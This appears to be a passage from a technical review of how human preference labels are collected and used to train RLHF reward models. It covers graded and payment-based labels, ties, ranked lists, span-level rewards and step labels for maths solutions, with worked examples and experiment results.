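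On 448 test pairs, their reward model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives about 85% for the second figure, on other held-out data.) These results are less impressive than they look, because in HelpSteer2 as a whole, 22% of pairs average out to a tie and another 33% to a slight preference. If the test pairs have a similar mix, a program that always answered "equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. The older losses, with cut-offs fitted after training, did worse than that, coming within one grade on fewer than half the pairs, so beating them proves little. On the usual benchmarks, the learned cut-offs mostly helped, but the result varied with the base model.

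Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce graded labels to a chosen and a rejected response, which discards the strength of the preference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished as the data grew. One possible reason is that a larger dataset has more similar pairs to pool, so the stated grades add less.

### Can order alone identify the best model?

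Whitfill and Slocum argue that better loss functions can't solve the problem if the labels record only the order of the responses. They prove that no training method using only such labels can always select the model the developer would most prefer.

The proof needs two prompts. Suppose two developers can each release model P or model Q. P gives the better response to the first prompt, Q gives the better response to the second, and the models are otherwise identical. The developers agree on which response is better for each prompt but attach different importance to the prompts.

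| | Value of P's lead on prompt 1 | Value of Q's lead on prompt 2 | Labels | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | P wins, then Q wins | P |
| Second developer | 1 | 10 | P wins, then Q wins | Q |

Both developers have the same labels, so any method will select the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model. More comparisons wouldn't help, because they would only repeat the same winners.

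The proof is valid, but it matters in practice only if training can't improve both prompts together. Whitfill and Slocum argue that it often can't. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it started. Some of that may be training noise, and a higher loss on one example doesn't show that improving it would have made another worse.

The theorem also treats each label as a fixed fact about which response is better, but real raters sometimes pick the worse one. If they do so less often as the difference between responses grows, the frequency of wins contains some information about strength. The Bradley-Terry model relies on this pattern. The disagreement is therefore about whether frequency reflects importance, and the spelling example gives good reason to doubt it.

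A developer may also be satisfied with a model that is nearly the best. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) acknowledges that comparisons can't identify the best response exactly, but describes recent work on how much value a policy trained on comparisons might lose. That work assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that their scores have been put on a common scale. It only partly answers Whitfill and Slocum, because it concerns combining different people's preferences about the same prompt, while their theorem is about one developer's priorities across prompts.

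### Asking raters to name a price

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy comes from economics. A rater picks the better response and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five dollars are worth five times as much as one dollar, they argue, while a rating of 5 needn't be five times as good as a rating of 1. Money also gives raters the same unit for every prompt. The reward model learns to match the payment $w$:

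$$\mathcal{L} = (\Delta - w)^2$$

For a payment of 3, gaps of 1 and 5 both give a loss of 4. Before training, Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, so that people who name large sums don't dominate. They prove that, with accurate payments for every possible pair, this method always selects the preferred model. They also adapt DPO to train a policy directly on the payments.

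Five raters gave more than 25,000 judgements in total and reported that naming an amount added only a little time. In one example with a high standardised payment (6.34), the prompt asked for common data structures and the worse response was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In an example with a low payment (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately.

Whitfill and Slocum then compared ordinary DPO with the payment version in three experiments. The first used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to say which model they preferred overall. The payment version selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, only the payment version was right in 32 and only DPO in 4. The other 12 counted as right for both because the rater had no preference. This is the most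 direct test of the theorem's practical importance, and the difference is statistically significant. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several ways of arranging the labelling and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the figures may overstate the benefit.

In the second experiment, a reward model supplied the labels instead of human raters. Ordinary DPO was trained only on which response the model scored higher, while the payment version was trained on the exact difference in scores. The payment version achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows how much recording preference strength could help if raters measured it perfectly. Human raters can't supply labels that precise, and in this experiment the same kind of scorer produced both the labels and the final evaluation scores.

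The third experiment used the human payments to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. On held-out pairs, the payment version favored the response that raters preferred 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs with higher payments, they got 56.7% and 52.8%. Weighting pairs by their importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more independent check, gave 49.0% and 46.0%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, DPO did better, at 66.7% against 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, the payment version won 5.9% of the time and DPO 3.8%.

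These results fit the claim that payments direct training towards the differences that matter, but both models were weak. An accuracy of 51% is barely better than guessing, and a model that wins 5.9% of its matches loses nearly all of them. Whitfill and Slocum gave no margins of error for this experiment. The results also changed a lot with the setting that limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. At one value, the payment version scored 65% and DPO scored 50%. At another, both scored 34%, well below chance.

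The labels have weaknesses too. Raters stated prices that they never had to pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were fairly similar, and if raters exaggerated every price by the same factor, the standardisation would remove it. But if they exaggerated more for some subjects, such as medical errors, than for others, this would distort the trade-offs the method is meant to get right. The dataset also pools the prices with amounts that some raters gave relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Each training example has only one rater's label, and in a small overlap test, raters agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

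The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), which studies the payment a person would accept to switch to the option they had rejected, finds that this assumption matters most when the amounts are small. In its setting, where people's tastes are fixed, the payment measures how well people understood the choice. If that carries over to chatbot responses, a low payment could mean the rater was unsure which response was right.

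One of Whitfill and Slocum's arguments against Bradley-Terry doesn't work. The model uses a bell-like logistic curve for the randomness in people's choices about a single pair, and assumes nothing about how differences in quality vary from one pair to the next. So their finding that the payments didn't follow that curve doesn't show, as they concluded, that the model's assumptions are false.

It may be enough to ask raters whether a preference is "strong" or "weak". *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find this easier than putting a number on it, and that many datasets already include such labels. It takes "strong" to mean that the difference in value exceeds a fixed threshold. To use these labels for trade-offs between prompts, raters would need to apply roughly the same threshold to a spelling mistake and a medical error.

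### Agreement, response time and ties

Developers can also look for signs of how strong a preference is in data they already have. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues tested three such signs on MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of responses. Their method sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference is stronger. For signs that vary between people, it sorts each rater's comparisons separately, so a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's.

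Agreement between the four raters worked best, raising the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over plain Bradley-Terry. Raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time didn't help. Agreement is expensive to collect if a developer doesn't already have several labels per pair. It also measures how consistently people notice a difference, so the spelling mistake and the medical error would both produce near-perfect agreement.

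The case for recording response time comes from psychology. In drift-diffusion models, a person gathers evidence until it clearly favors one option, which takes less time when the preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) argues that recording the time can therefore reduce the number of comparisons a developer needs. In simulations, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues matched the performance of plain Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% of the data, but they had generated the response times from the strength of the preferences. MultiPref's raters had to grade several qualities and write justifications, which probably hid any link between response time and preference strength. Long responses also take longer to read, even when the preference is clear.

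A rater's confidence is another possible sign of how much better a response is, but it is easy to confuse with the strength of the preference. A rater can be certain about a trivial difference, such as a missing comma, and unsure about an important one, such as which of two drug doses is safe. Llama 2's lowest grade combined confidence and strength by covering both negligible differences and unsure raters. Choices with higher grades were still easier to predict. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the raters' choice 80.7% of the time for pairs graded "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time for pairs in the lowest grade. That grade became much more common as Llama 2 improved and its responses became harder to tell apart.

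Ties are the weakest preferences, and developers often discard them, as Wang and colleagues did. Meta also filtered out similar responses for Llama 3. Since the 1960s, statisticians have had versions of Bradley-Terry that include a separate probability for a tie. In one version, a tie is more likely when the score gap falls within a band around zero. If the band runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the chance of a tie is 24% when the scores are equal and 11% when they differ by two points.

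A tie may also depend more on the prompt than on the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three sets of public votes in which users compared two chatbots' responses, and 30% to 40% of the votes were ties. Ties were about a third more common on the easiest prompts and on the most objective ones, but their frequency depended little on how close the two models were in the rankings. Ignoring ties when updating the rankings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 0.5% to 3%. These results are a reason not to treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally capable. But a reward model scores individual responses, and two chatbots that both correctly name the capital of France have given equally good ones. Keeping such pairs in the training data can teach the reward model that the remaining differences in wording don't matter.

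## Do ranked lists teach a reward model more than separate pairs?

A ranked list teaches a reward model more than a single comparison does, but less than the number of pairs it contains would suggest. Developers can train on the whole ranking at once or split it into pairs, and neither method has consistently done better in experiments so far. Most of those experiments used rankings made by AI models, so they can't show how well human rankings work.

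### Why six pairs are not six judgements

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, but some of these pairs follow from others. If a rater puts A above C and C above B, then A must also be above B, so the third pair adds no new information.

A ranking of four responses can be split into six pairwise comparisons, but it contains at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6, bits of information because four responses have only 24 possible orders. Six comparisons between unrelated pairs could contain up to six bits. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons and at most about 18.5 bits, while 36 unrelated comparisons could contain up to 36 bits.

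Separate comparisons can also expose a rater's contradictions, whereas a ranking is always consistent, even if the rater was careless. A rater who judges four responses pair by pair might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers fit a single order, so a rater who clicked at random would usually contradict themselves.

### The probability of a whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. If $y_1$ is the top response and $y_K$ the bottom one, then

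$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. In the example about atmospheric gases, the rater's order was A, C, B. Suppose the reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, respectively. The chance that A comes first is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 66.5%. The chance that C then beats B is $e/(e+1)$, or 73.1%. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 48.6% for the whole ranking, so the loss is 0.72.

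A developer who splits the ranking into pairs instead adds three Bradley-Terry losses: 0.31 for A over C, 0.13 for A over B and 0.31 for C over B, totaling 0.75. The totals are similar, but the split version counts A's win over B as separate evidence.

Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is in the list. Near-copies break this assumption. If the list gains a second answer almost identical to A, also worth 2 points, C's predicted chance of coming first falls from 24% to 15%. But a rater who likes C better than A will probably like it better than the near-copy too, so the real chance should hardly change. This matters for RLHF because responses sampled from the same model are often alike. Splitting the list into pairs avoids this error because each pair is modeled alone, but it would still count C's wins over A and its near-copy as independent.

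### How InstructGPT used rankings

The best-known use of human rankings was in training InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI asked raters to rank four to nine responses per prompt because this produced comparisons faster, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts.

OpenAI split the rankings into pairs. When its researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on the same text eight times in one pass. The researchers then put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, which produces one combined update. With this change, the reward model overfitted less and predicted held-out choices much better. Training also took less compute,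 because the model scored each response once instead of once per pair.

OpenAI also averaged the loss over the pairs from each prompt. Lambert explains that without this step, prompts with more responses would dominate training because they generate more pairs. But averaging gives longer rankings too little weight. A ranking of nine responses counts the same as a ranking of four, though it can contain four times as much information. Summing the loss over the pairs would give the ranking of nine six times the weight.

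### Does a joint loss use the data better?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared InstructGPT's split method with a joint method, which trains on the whole ranking through Plackett-Luce. They assumed that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the true scores as the data grows, but the joint method has a smaller variance in large samples, so it needs fewer rankings for the same precision. In simulations with lists of four and nine, the joint method had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and the difference was larger with nine.

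The advantage is easiest to calculate when all the responses are equally good. Fisher information measures how precisely the scores can be estimated from a judgement. Picking the best of $m$ equally good responses contributes $(m-1)/m$, so one pairwise comparison contributes 1/2. Ranking four responses means picking the best of four, then of three, then of two, which contributes 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or 1.92. That is as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons. The last column shows the results of the same kind of calculation for the split method.

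| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in separate comparisons, joint loss | Worth in separate comparisons, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

In this case, splitting a ranking into pairs wastes about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine. Most of the benefit therefore comes from collecting the ranking, and the choice of loss matters less. The figures would change if the responses differed in quality, or if people ranked nine responses less carefully than they compare two.

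With limited data, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the joint method grew weaker as lists got longer, which they attributed to a loose proof. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) proved a guarantee that improves with list length, for a method that favors the most uncertain responses when selecting which to have ranked. With enough rounds, their bound on the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{KT}$ for $T$ rankings of $K$ responses, so making the lists four times as long halves the bound. Its main term is the same when the rankings are split into pairs.

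Lee and colleagues then tested the method on simulated data and on real questions with a choice of candidate answers, which a Mistral-7B reward model ranked. The error fell as the lists grew, up to seven answers in the real-data tests. In the simulations, splitting did better than the joint loss, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. But Lee and colleagues attribute the joint version's worse results to having to approximate an average over possible rankings when choosing what to show the rater. They counted each ranking as one round whatever its length, so the experiment ignores the extra work of ranking a longer list.

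### Experiments on the same rankings

The cleanest recent comparison comes from robotics. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, rank pictures of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task. They trained reward models on rankings of three, four or five pictures, with each ranking either kept whole or split into pairs, and then used each reward model to train the robot.

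Splitting the rankings into pairs gave a higher success rate than the joint loss in six of the nine combinations of task and list length, and a lower one in the other three. The largest difference was on the button-pressing task with rankings of five, where the success rate was 26% with the joint loss and 7% with splitting. This difference was significant before correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.045) but not after (p = 0.41). Katkuri and colleagues still take it as a sign that keeping the full ranking can help with longer lists. With five runs per setting and standard errors as high as 22 points, the experiment was too small to detect an advantage of the size in the table above.

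More surprisingly, rankings did no better than separate pairs. Four single comparisons per round produced an average success rate of 55%, while four rankings per round produced 52% with the joint loss and 54% with splitting. Each ranking contained between three and ten pairs, so rankings should have given the robot much better guidance. The robot also had room to improve, since training on the simulator's true reward achieved 100% and 88% on the two harder tasks. The image model may have made more mistakes with longer lists, or something other than the number of labels may have limited the robot.

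Rankings look better in results for language models, though these results also rely on AI labels. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, had five models of varying ability answer each prompt and sorted the answers with a reward model. Given the same number of training steps, a Plackett-Luce version of DPO reproduced the order of the answers better than ordinary DPO. However, the Plackett-Luce version may have trained on more data, because one ranking of five answers contains ten pairs. Haldar and colleagues also kept only rankings in which neighbouring answers had clearly different scores, which removes the cases that human raters would find hardest.

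The paper's own method raises the probability of responses in proportion to how many others they beat and lowers the probability of those that lose, with more weight on pairs further apart in the ranking. It beat the Plackett-Luce version. If that result holds for human rankings, Plackett-Luce may not be the best way to use a list even when a joint loss helps.

Other listwise losses give the top of the list more weight. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes LiPO as weighting each pair by how much swapping its two responses would change a ranking metric. One common metric, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives earlier positions more credit. If A, C and B have grades of 2, 1 and 0, swapping A and B would change the unnormalised metric by 1.5, swapping A and C by 0.74, and swapping C and B by only 0.13. Training would therefore concentrate on keeping A first. This suits best-of-n,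 which uses only the top response, but it gives a developer less information about how bad B is.

### Long lists and the middle ranks

Longer lists are harder to rank because the rater has to keep more responses in mind. Zhu and colleagues cite advice from decision research to ask people about no more than seven options, but some of InstructGPT's raters had to rank nine responses.

The middle of a list is also likely to be less reliable than the ends. If the quality of the responses follows a bell curve, most of them are near the average. In a list of nine, the best response is on average 0.55 standard deviations ahead of the second, while the fifth is only 0.27 from each of its neighbours. As with pairwise comparisons, raters are less reliable when responses are similar, a problem OpenAI noted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Raters who must rank the full list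 have to order such responses even if they are guessing.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) allows for such errors by mixing in some of the loss for the worst possible ranking, which is the reverse of the model's current order. In the gases example, the reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72. With a weight of 10%, it brings the total to 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 3.72, or 1.02. This penalty discourages the model from spreading the scores too far apart. It largely preserved performance on clean labels and helped most when Wu and colleagues severely corrupted the top ranks. Mistakes about the best response may therefore do more harm than mistakes in the middle of the ranking.

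### Asking for part of a ranking

Developers can spare annotators the hardest decisions by asking for less than a full ranking. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes several options, including marking only the best or worst few responses and sorting responses into quality tiers. The options compare as follows for four responses.

| What the rater does | Pairs settled | Maximum information |
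|---|---|---|
| Picks the best | 3 of 6 | 2.0 bits |
| Sorts into a top two and a bottom two | 4 of 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Picks the best and the worst | 5 of 6 | 3.6 bits |
| Ranks all four | 6 of 6 | 4.6 bits |

Picking the best and worst of four responses settles every pair except the middle two. The share of pairs settled this way falls as lists get longer, to 15 of 36 for nine responses.

Picking only the best response from a list adds little over a single pairwise comparison. By the Fisher calculation, choosing the best of four equally good responses is worth 1.5 separate comparisons, and the value stays below two however long the list is. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) similarly finds that, under the Plackett-Luce model, learning from only the winner of a larger set is no faster than learning from pairs, whereas an ordered list of the top $m$ cuts the number of rounds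 needed by a factor of about $m$.

Tiers need a different loss because the rater hasn't ordered the responses within each tier. Three tiers of three responses each are compatible with 216 complete rankings, and an exact Plackett-Luce loss would have to sum the probabilities of all of them. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes Mult-DPO, which minimises a simpler upper bound on that loss. A developer can also split the tiers into pairs and either drop the ties or use them. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using web searches, used ties by averaging the losses for the two possible winners.

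A developer can also build a ranked list from ordinary comparisons. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this for robot behaviour, using only the answers "better", "worse" and "equal". To add an eighth response to a list of seven, a rater can compare it with the middle one, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. Three answers are enough to establish its order relative to all seven. But a wrong first answer puts the new response in the wrong half of the list, which can make its order relative to several other responses wrong too.

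## Does marking faulty passages or steps beat judging the whole response?

Marking the faulty parts of a response makes a reward model much better at finding faults, but there is less evidence that it trains a better policy. The main alternative is to keep the simpler labels for whole responses and use them to estimate where the faults are.

### How one score reaches the right words

Ordinary RLHF assigns the whole reward to the last token of the response, which makes credit assignment hard (*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, 2025).

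Training works anyway, partly because PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 1 after the first sentence of answer B, on atmospheric gases, and −0.5 after the second, which gives the wrong figure for oxygen. PPO then attributes the 1.5-point drop to the second sentence and makes similar sentences less likely. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF succeeds with one score per response partly because PPO passes the final reward back to earlier text in this way. But the value model first has to learn from many examples that sentences like this one tend to precede low scores, which would be much easier with a reward on the sentence itself.

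Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, placed rewards inside the response and used a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $k$ stands for a kind of fault and $j$ for a segment of the response. $R_k$ is the reward model for that fault, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so each segment's reward is given at its last token. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the text before it.

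In the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues checked relevance in each sub-sentence (split at commas and semicolons), facts in each sentence, and completeness once per response. A segment scored +1 if the reward model detected no fault and −1 if it detected one. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The table applies this scoring to answer B. It leaves out the drift penalty and assumes that the reward models make no errors, that they classify the sentence about oxygen as relevant, and that the completeness score is 1.

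| Segment of answer B | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The three most common gases are nitrogen," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| "oxygen and argon." | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| "Oxygen makes up about 78% of dry air." | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The total is 1.2. If B had stopped after "argon", it would have scored 1.4, so the false sentence lowered its score by 0.2. With the right figure, the sentence would have added 0.8. The formula therefore gives the policy a larger reward for correcting the sentence than for deleting it, which is probably what a developer wants.

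Under the same weights, padding an answer with true but irrelevant statements can raise its total score. A true but irrelevant sentence without commas loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for accuracy, which adds 0.2 to the total.

### What happened when sentences were rewarded

Wu and colleagues ran two experiments, and the simpler one better tests the effect of reward density, or how often the policy receives a reward. They trained GPT-2 to write non-toxic continuations of web text. Both kinds of reward came from Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier trained on millions of human labels. In the holistic version, the policy received a reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the sentence version, the reward for each sentence was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it, so a sentence that raised toxicity from 0.1 to 0.7 received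 −0.6.

These sentence rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so the two versions rank finished texts from the same prompt identically and differ only in when the reward arrives.

| | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity is the worst score among four samples per prompt, averaged over prompts and three training runs. Sentence rewards also lowered it in fewer training steps. The sentence version had a weaker drift penalty, but this probably doesn't explain the result. The search for the best settings ended with a penalty of 0.1 for the sentence version and 0.3 for the holistic one. A weaker penalty generally allowed lower toxicity, but it also tended to make the text less fluent, and the sentence version was more fluent.

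In this experiment, the classifier scored longer and longer portions of the text, and Wu and colleagues took the differences between its scores. No rater marked individual sentences. The experiment is good evidence for giving the policy rewards earlier, but it doesn't show that developers need to collect finer labels to do so.

The question-answering experiment did use human marks. The policy was T5-large, a small model by current standards, which answered ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with the prompt. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task then marked faults in its responses to about 2,800 other questions. For comparison, workers from the same group judged all six pairs among four responses to each question, which gave nearly 15,000 pairs after ties were removed. Both kinds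 of labelling took about the same time per question.

The reward models' own estimates give these error rates on the test questions:

| Policy | Sub-sentences with a relevance fault | Sentences with a factual fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 48.7% | 25.1% |
| RLHF on preferences | 51.8% | 21.9% |
| RLHF on marked faults | 48.7% | 18.4% |

These estimates are biased towards the last row, because that policy was trained with the same reward models. But human raters who marked responses to 200 test questions also found fewer faults of both kinds after marked-fault training than after preference training. Preference training had made the responses more accurate than before, but also more irrelevant or repetitive. The raters judged the marked-fault policy's response more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5% and tied in the rest. A difference that large on 200 questions is unlikely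 to be due to chance (p of about 0.01).

Raters' overall judgements were closer. They preferred the marked-fault policy's response in 30.5% of cases (61) and the preference policy's in 24.5% (49), with 45% ties. Chance would often produce a difference this large (p of about 0.3). But the preference policy didn't win even though it had trained on this kind of overall judgement.

Wu and colleagues introduced smaller units and named faults at the same time, so their experiment can't show which made the difference. They could have separated the two explanations by training a third policy with the same three reward models, each giving a single reward at the end of the response. In addition, the completeness reward was a score for the whole response. Its training pairs came from an automatic procedure that compared responses with the raters' corrected versions, so part of the benefit came from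 rewrites rather than marks.

Wu and colleagues also report that the completeness model picked the better response in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the holistic preference model. They take this to mean that a specific question is less ambiguous than a general one. That is plausible, but the two models were predicting different kinds of labels. The completeness labels came from a fixed calculation, which is more consistent than raters weighing several faults against each other. The preference model's low accuracy does help explain why preference training did poorly here, since a reward model that is right 57% of the time gives the policy very little guidance.

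### Changing the weights

Separate reward models let the developer change what the policy prioritises without collecting new labels. For example, Wu and colleagues varied the weight for relevance while keeping the weights for facts and completeness fixed.

| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences free of relevance faults | Sentences free of factual faults | Completeness score | Average length, relative to a weight of 0.3 |
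|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 111% |

With a lower relevance weight, the policy wrote longer responses that copied more from the passages. These were more accurate and complete, but less relevant to the question. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, responses became 76% longer, which is the padding we would expect from the arithmetic for answer B. When they removed the factual model instead, the policy gave short answers that didn't use the passages, and it made up more facts.

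A developer who uses a single preference model can't make these adjustments directly, because the raters have already weighed the faults against each other. With separate rewards, somebody has to choose the weights. Wu and colleagues searched for values that let all three rewards rise during training. That is a reasonable technical criterion, but it doesn't show that users want that balance.

### When smaller units are worse

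Raters seldom agree on exactly where a fault begins and ends. In answer B, one rater could reasonably underline "78%" and another "Oxygen", since changing either one makes the sentence true. A third might underline the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues had two workers mark the same 300 responses and found little agreement on exact boundaries, but the workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance fault and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual fault. The researchers therefore converted the marks to labels for sub-sentences and sentences. They also discarded relevance marks shorter than five words, which mostly covered trivial text or came from very strict workers.

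Some of that agreement is chance. Workers agreed 85% of the time on whether a response was complete, but they called 75% of the responses incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.6. This is still higher than most of the figures for comparisons earlier in this report, though the tasks differ too much to rank them directly.

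Single tokens are also hard to judge in isolation. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) points out that a token's contribution often depends on what comes after it, and that a phrase is usually a more meaningful unit. For example, the word "about" in answer B can't be judged without the number that follows it.

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared spans with tokens directly. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each response, then quoted the passages that were good or poor according to the critique. Each token in a good passage scored +1, each token in a poor one −1, and the rest 0. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learned to produce such critiques and marks, and PPO used the marks as rewards. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, measured by ROUGE-L, which compares the wording with a human-written summary.

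| Training method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.195 |
| PPO with one score per response | 0.262 |
| PPO with a label on every token | 0.196 |
| PPO with marked spans, no written critique | 0.275 |
| PPO with marked spans and critique | 0.291 |

Labelling every token did no better than skipping reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that this approach gave a positive or negative label to about 70% of tokens, many of them function words such as "the", while the span method labelled about 30%. The problem was probably that it labelled words that were neither good nor bad, rather than that tokens are too small a unit, because the span method also rewards individual tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) reports that token rewards derived from minimal edits, which mark only the words an editor changed, improved win rates by up to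 5.1% with the same amount of data.

Spans aren't reliably better than a single score either. On programming problems, Wang and colleagues got a 66.1% success rate with spans and critiques, 62.5% with ordinary PPO, and 59.2% with spans that GPT-4o had marked without reasoning first. A badly placed reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction on specific words, which may do more damage than a vague reward for the whole response. Because GPT-4o marked the spans, these results don't show how human-marked spans would perform.

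Wang and colleagues also calculate that, with typical settings, a fault 20 tokens from the end gets 2.8 times as much weight when the reward falls on the fault instead of on the last token. The calculation leaves out the value model, which is meant to offset the delay, so the real advantage should be smaller.

### Labelling the steps of a solution

Mathematics offers more natural units than prose, because a solution already comes in steps and each step is usually right or wrong. Suppose a train covers 60 km in 40 minutes and a model has to find its speed in km/h:

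1. 40 minutes is two-thirds of an hour.
2. 60 divided by two-thirds is 40.
3. The speed is 40 km/h.

The second step is wrong, since the division gives 90. An outcome label records only that the final answer is wrong. A step label records that the first step is right and the second is not. A reward model trained on step labels, which the field calls a process reward model, predicts a probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. If $c_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

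$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left[\,c_t \log p_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\right]$$

If the model gives the correct first step a 0.9 probability of being right and the incorrect second step 0.7, the loss is 0.11 + 1.20 = 1.31, nearly all of it from the undetected error. Lambert explains that training applies this loss only at the end of each step, and that some datasets add a neutral label. Developers often drop the steps after the first error, since a step that correctly follows from a wrong number is hard to call right or wrong.

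Outcome labels can also reward bad reasoning. A solution with two errors that cancel out still has a correct final answer, and *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that training on outcomes may encourage such solutions.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) did the early work on step labels. Lightman's team paid people to label the steps of solutions and released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. According to *StepWiser* (2025), the reward model trained on these labels was significantly better at picking the best of n solutions than one trained on outcomes. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that Lightman's team also found that raters need to identify only the first wrong step. But the labelling was slow and expensive, and most later researchers have tried to automate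 it.

The usual automatic way to label steps is Monte Carlo estimation. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the model reaches the known answer. This needs no rater, but it measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is right. If the model repairs a wrong step in 10% of its attempts, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 57% of the time, and under a common rule one success is enough to label the step correct. In a very hard problem, the model can fail all eight attempts from a correct step, which is then labelled wrong.

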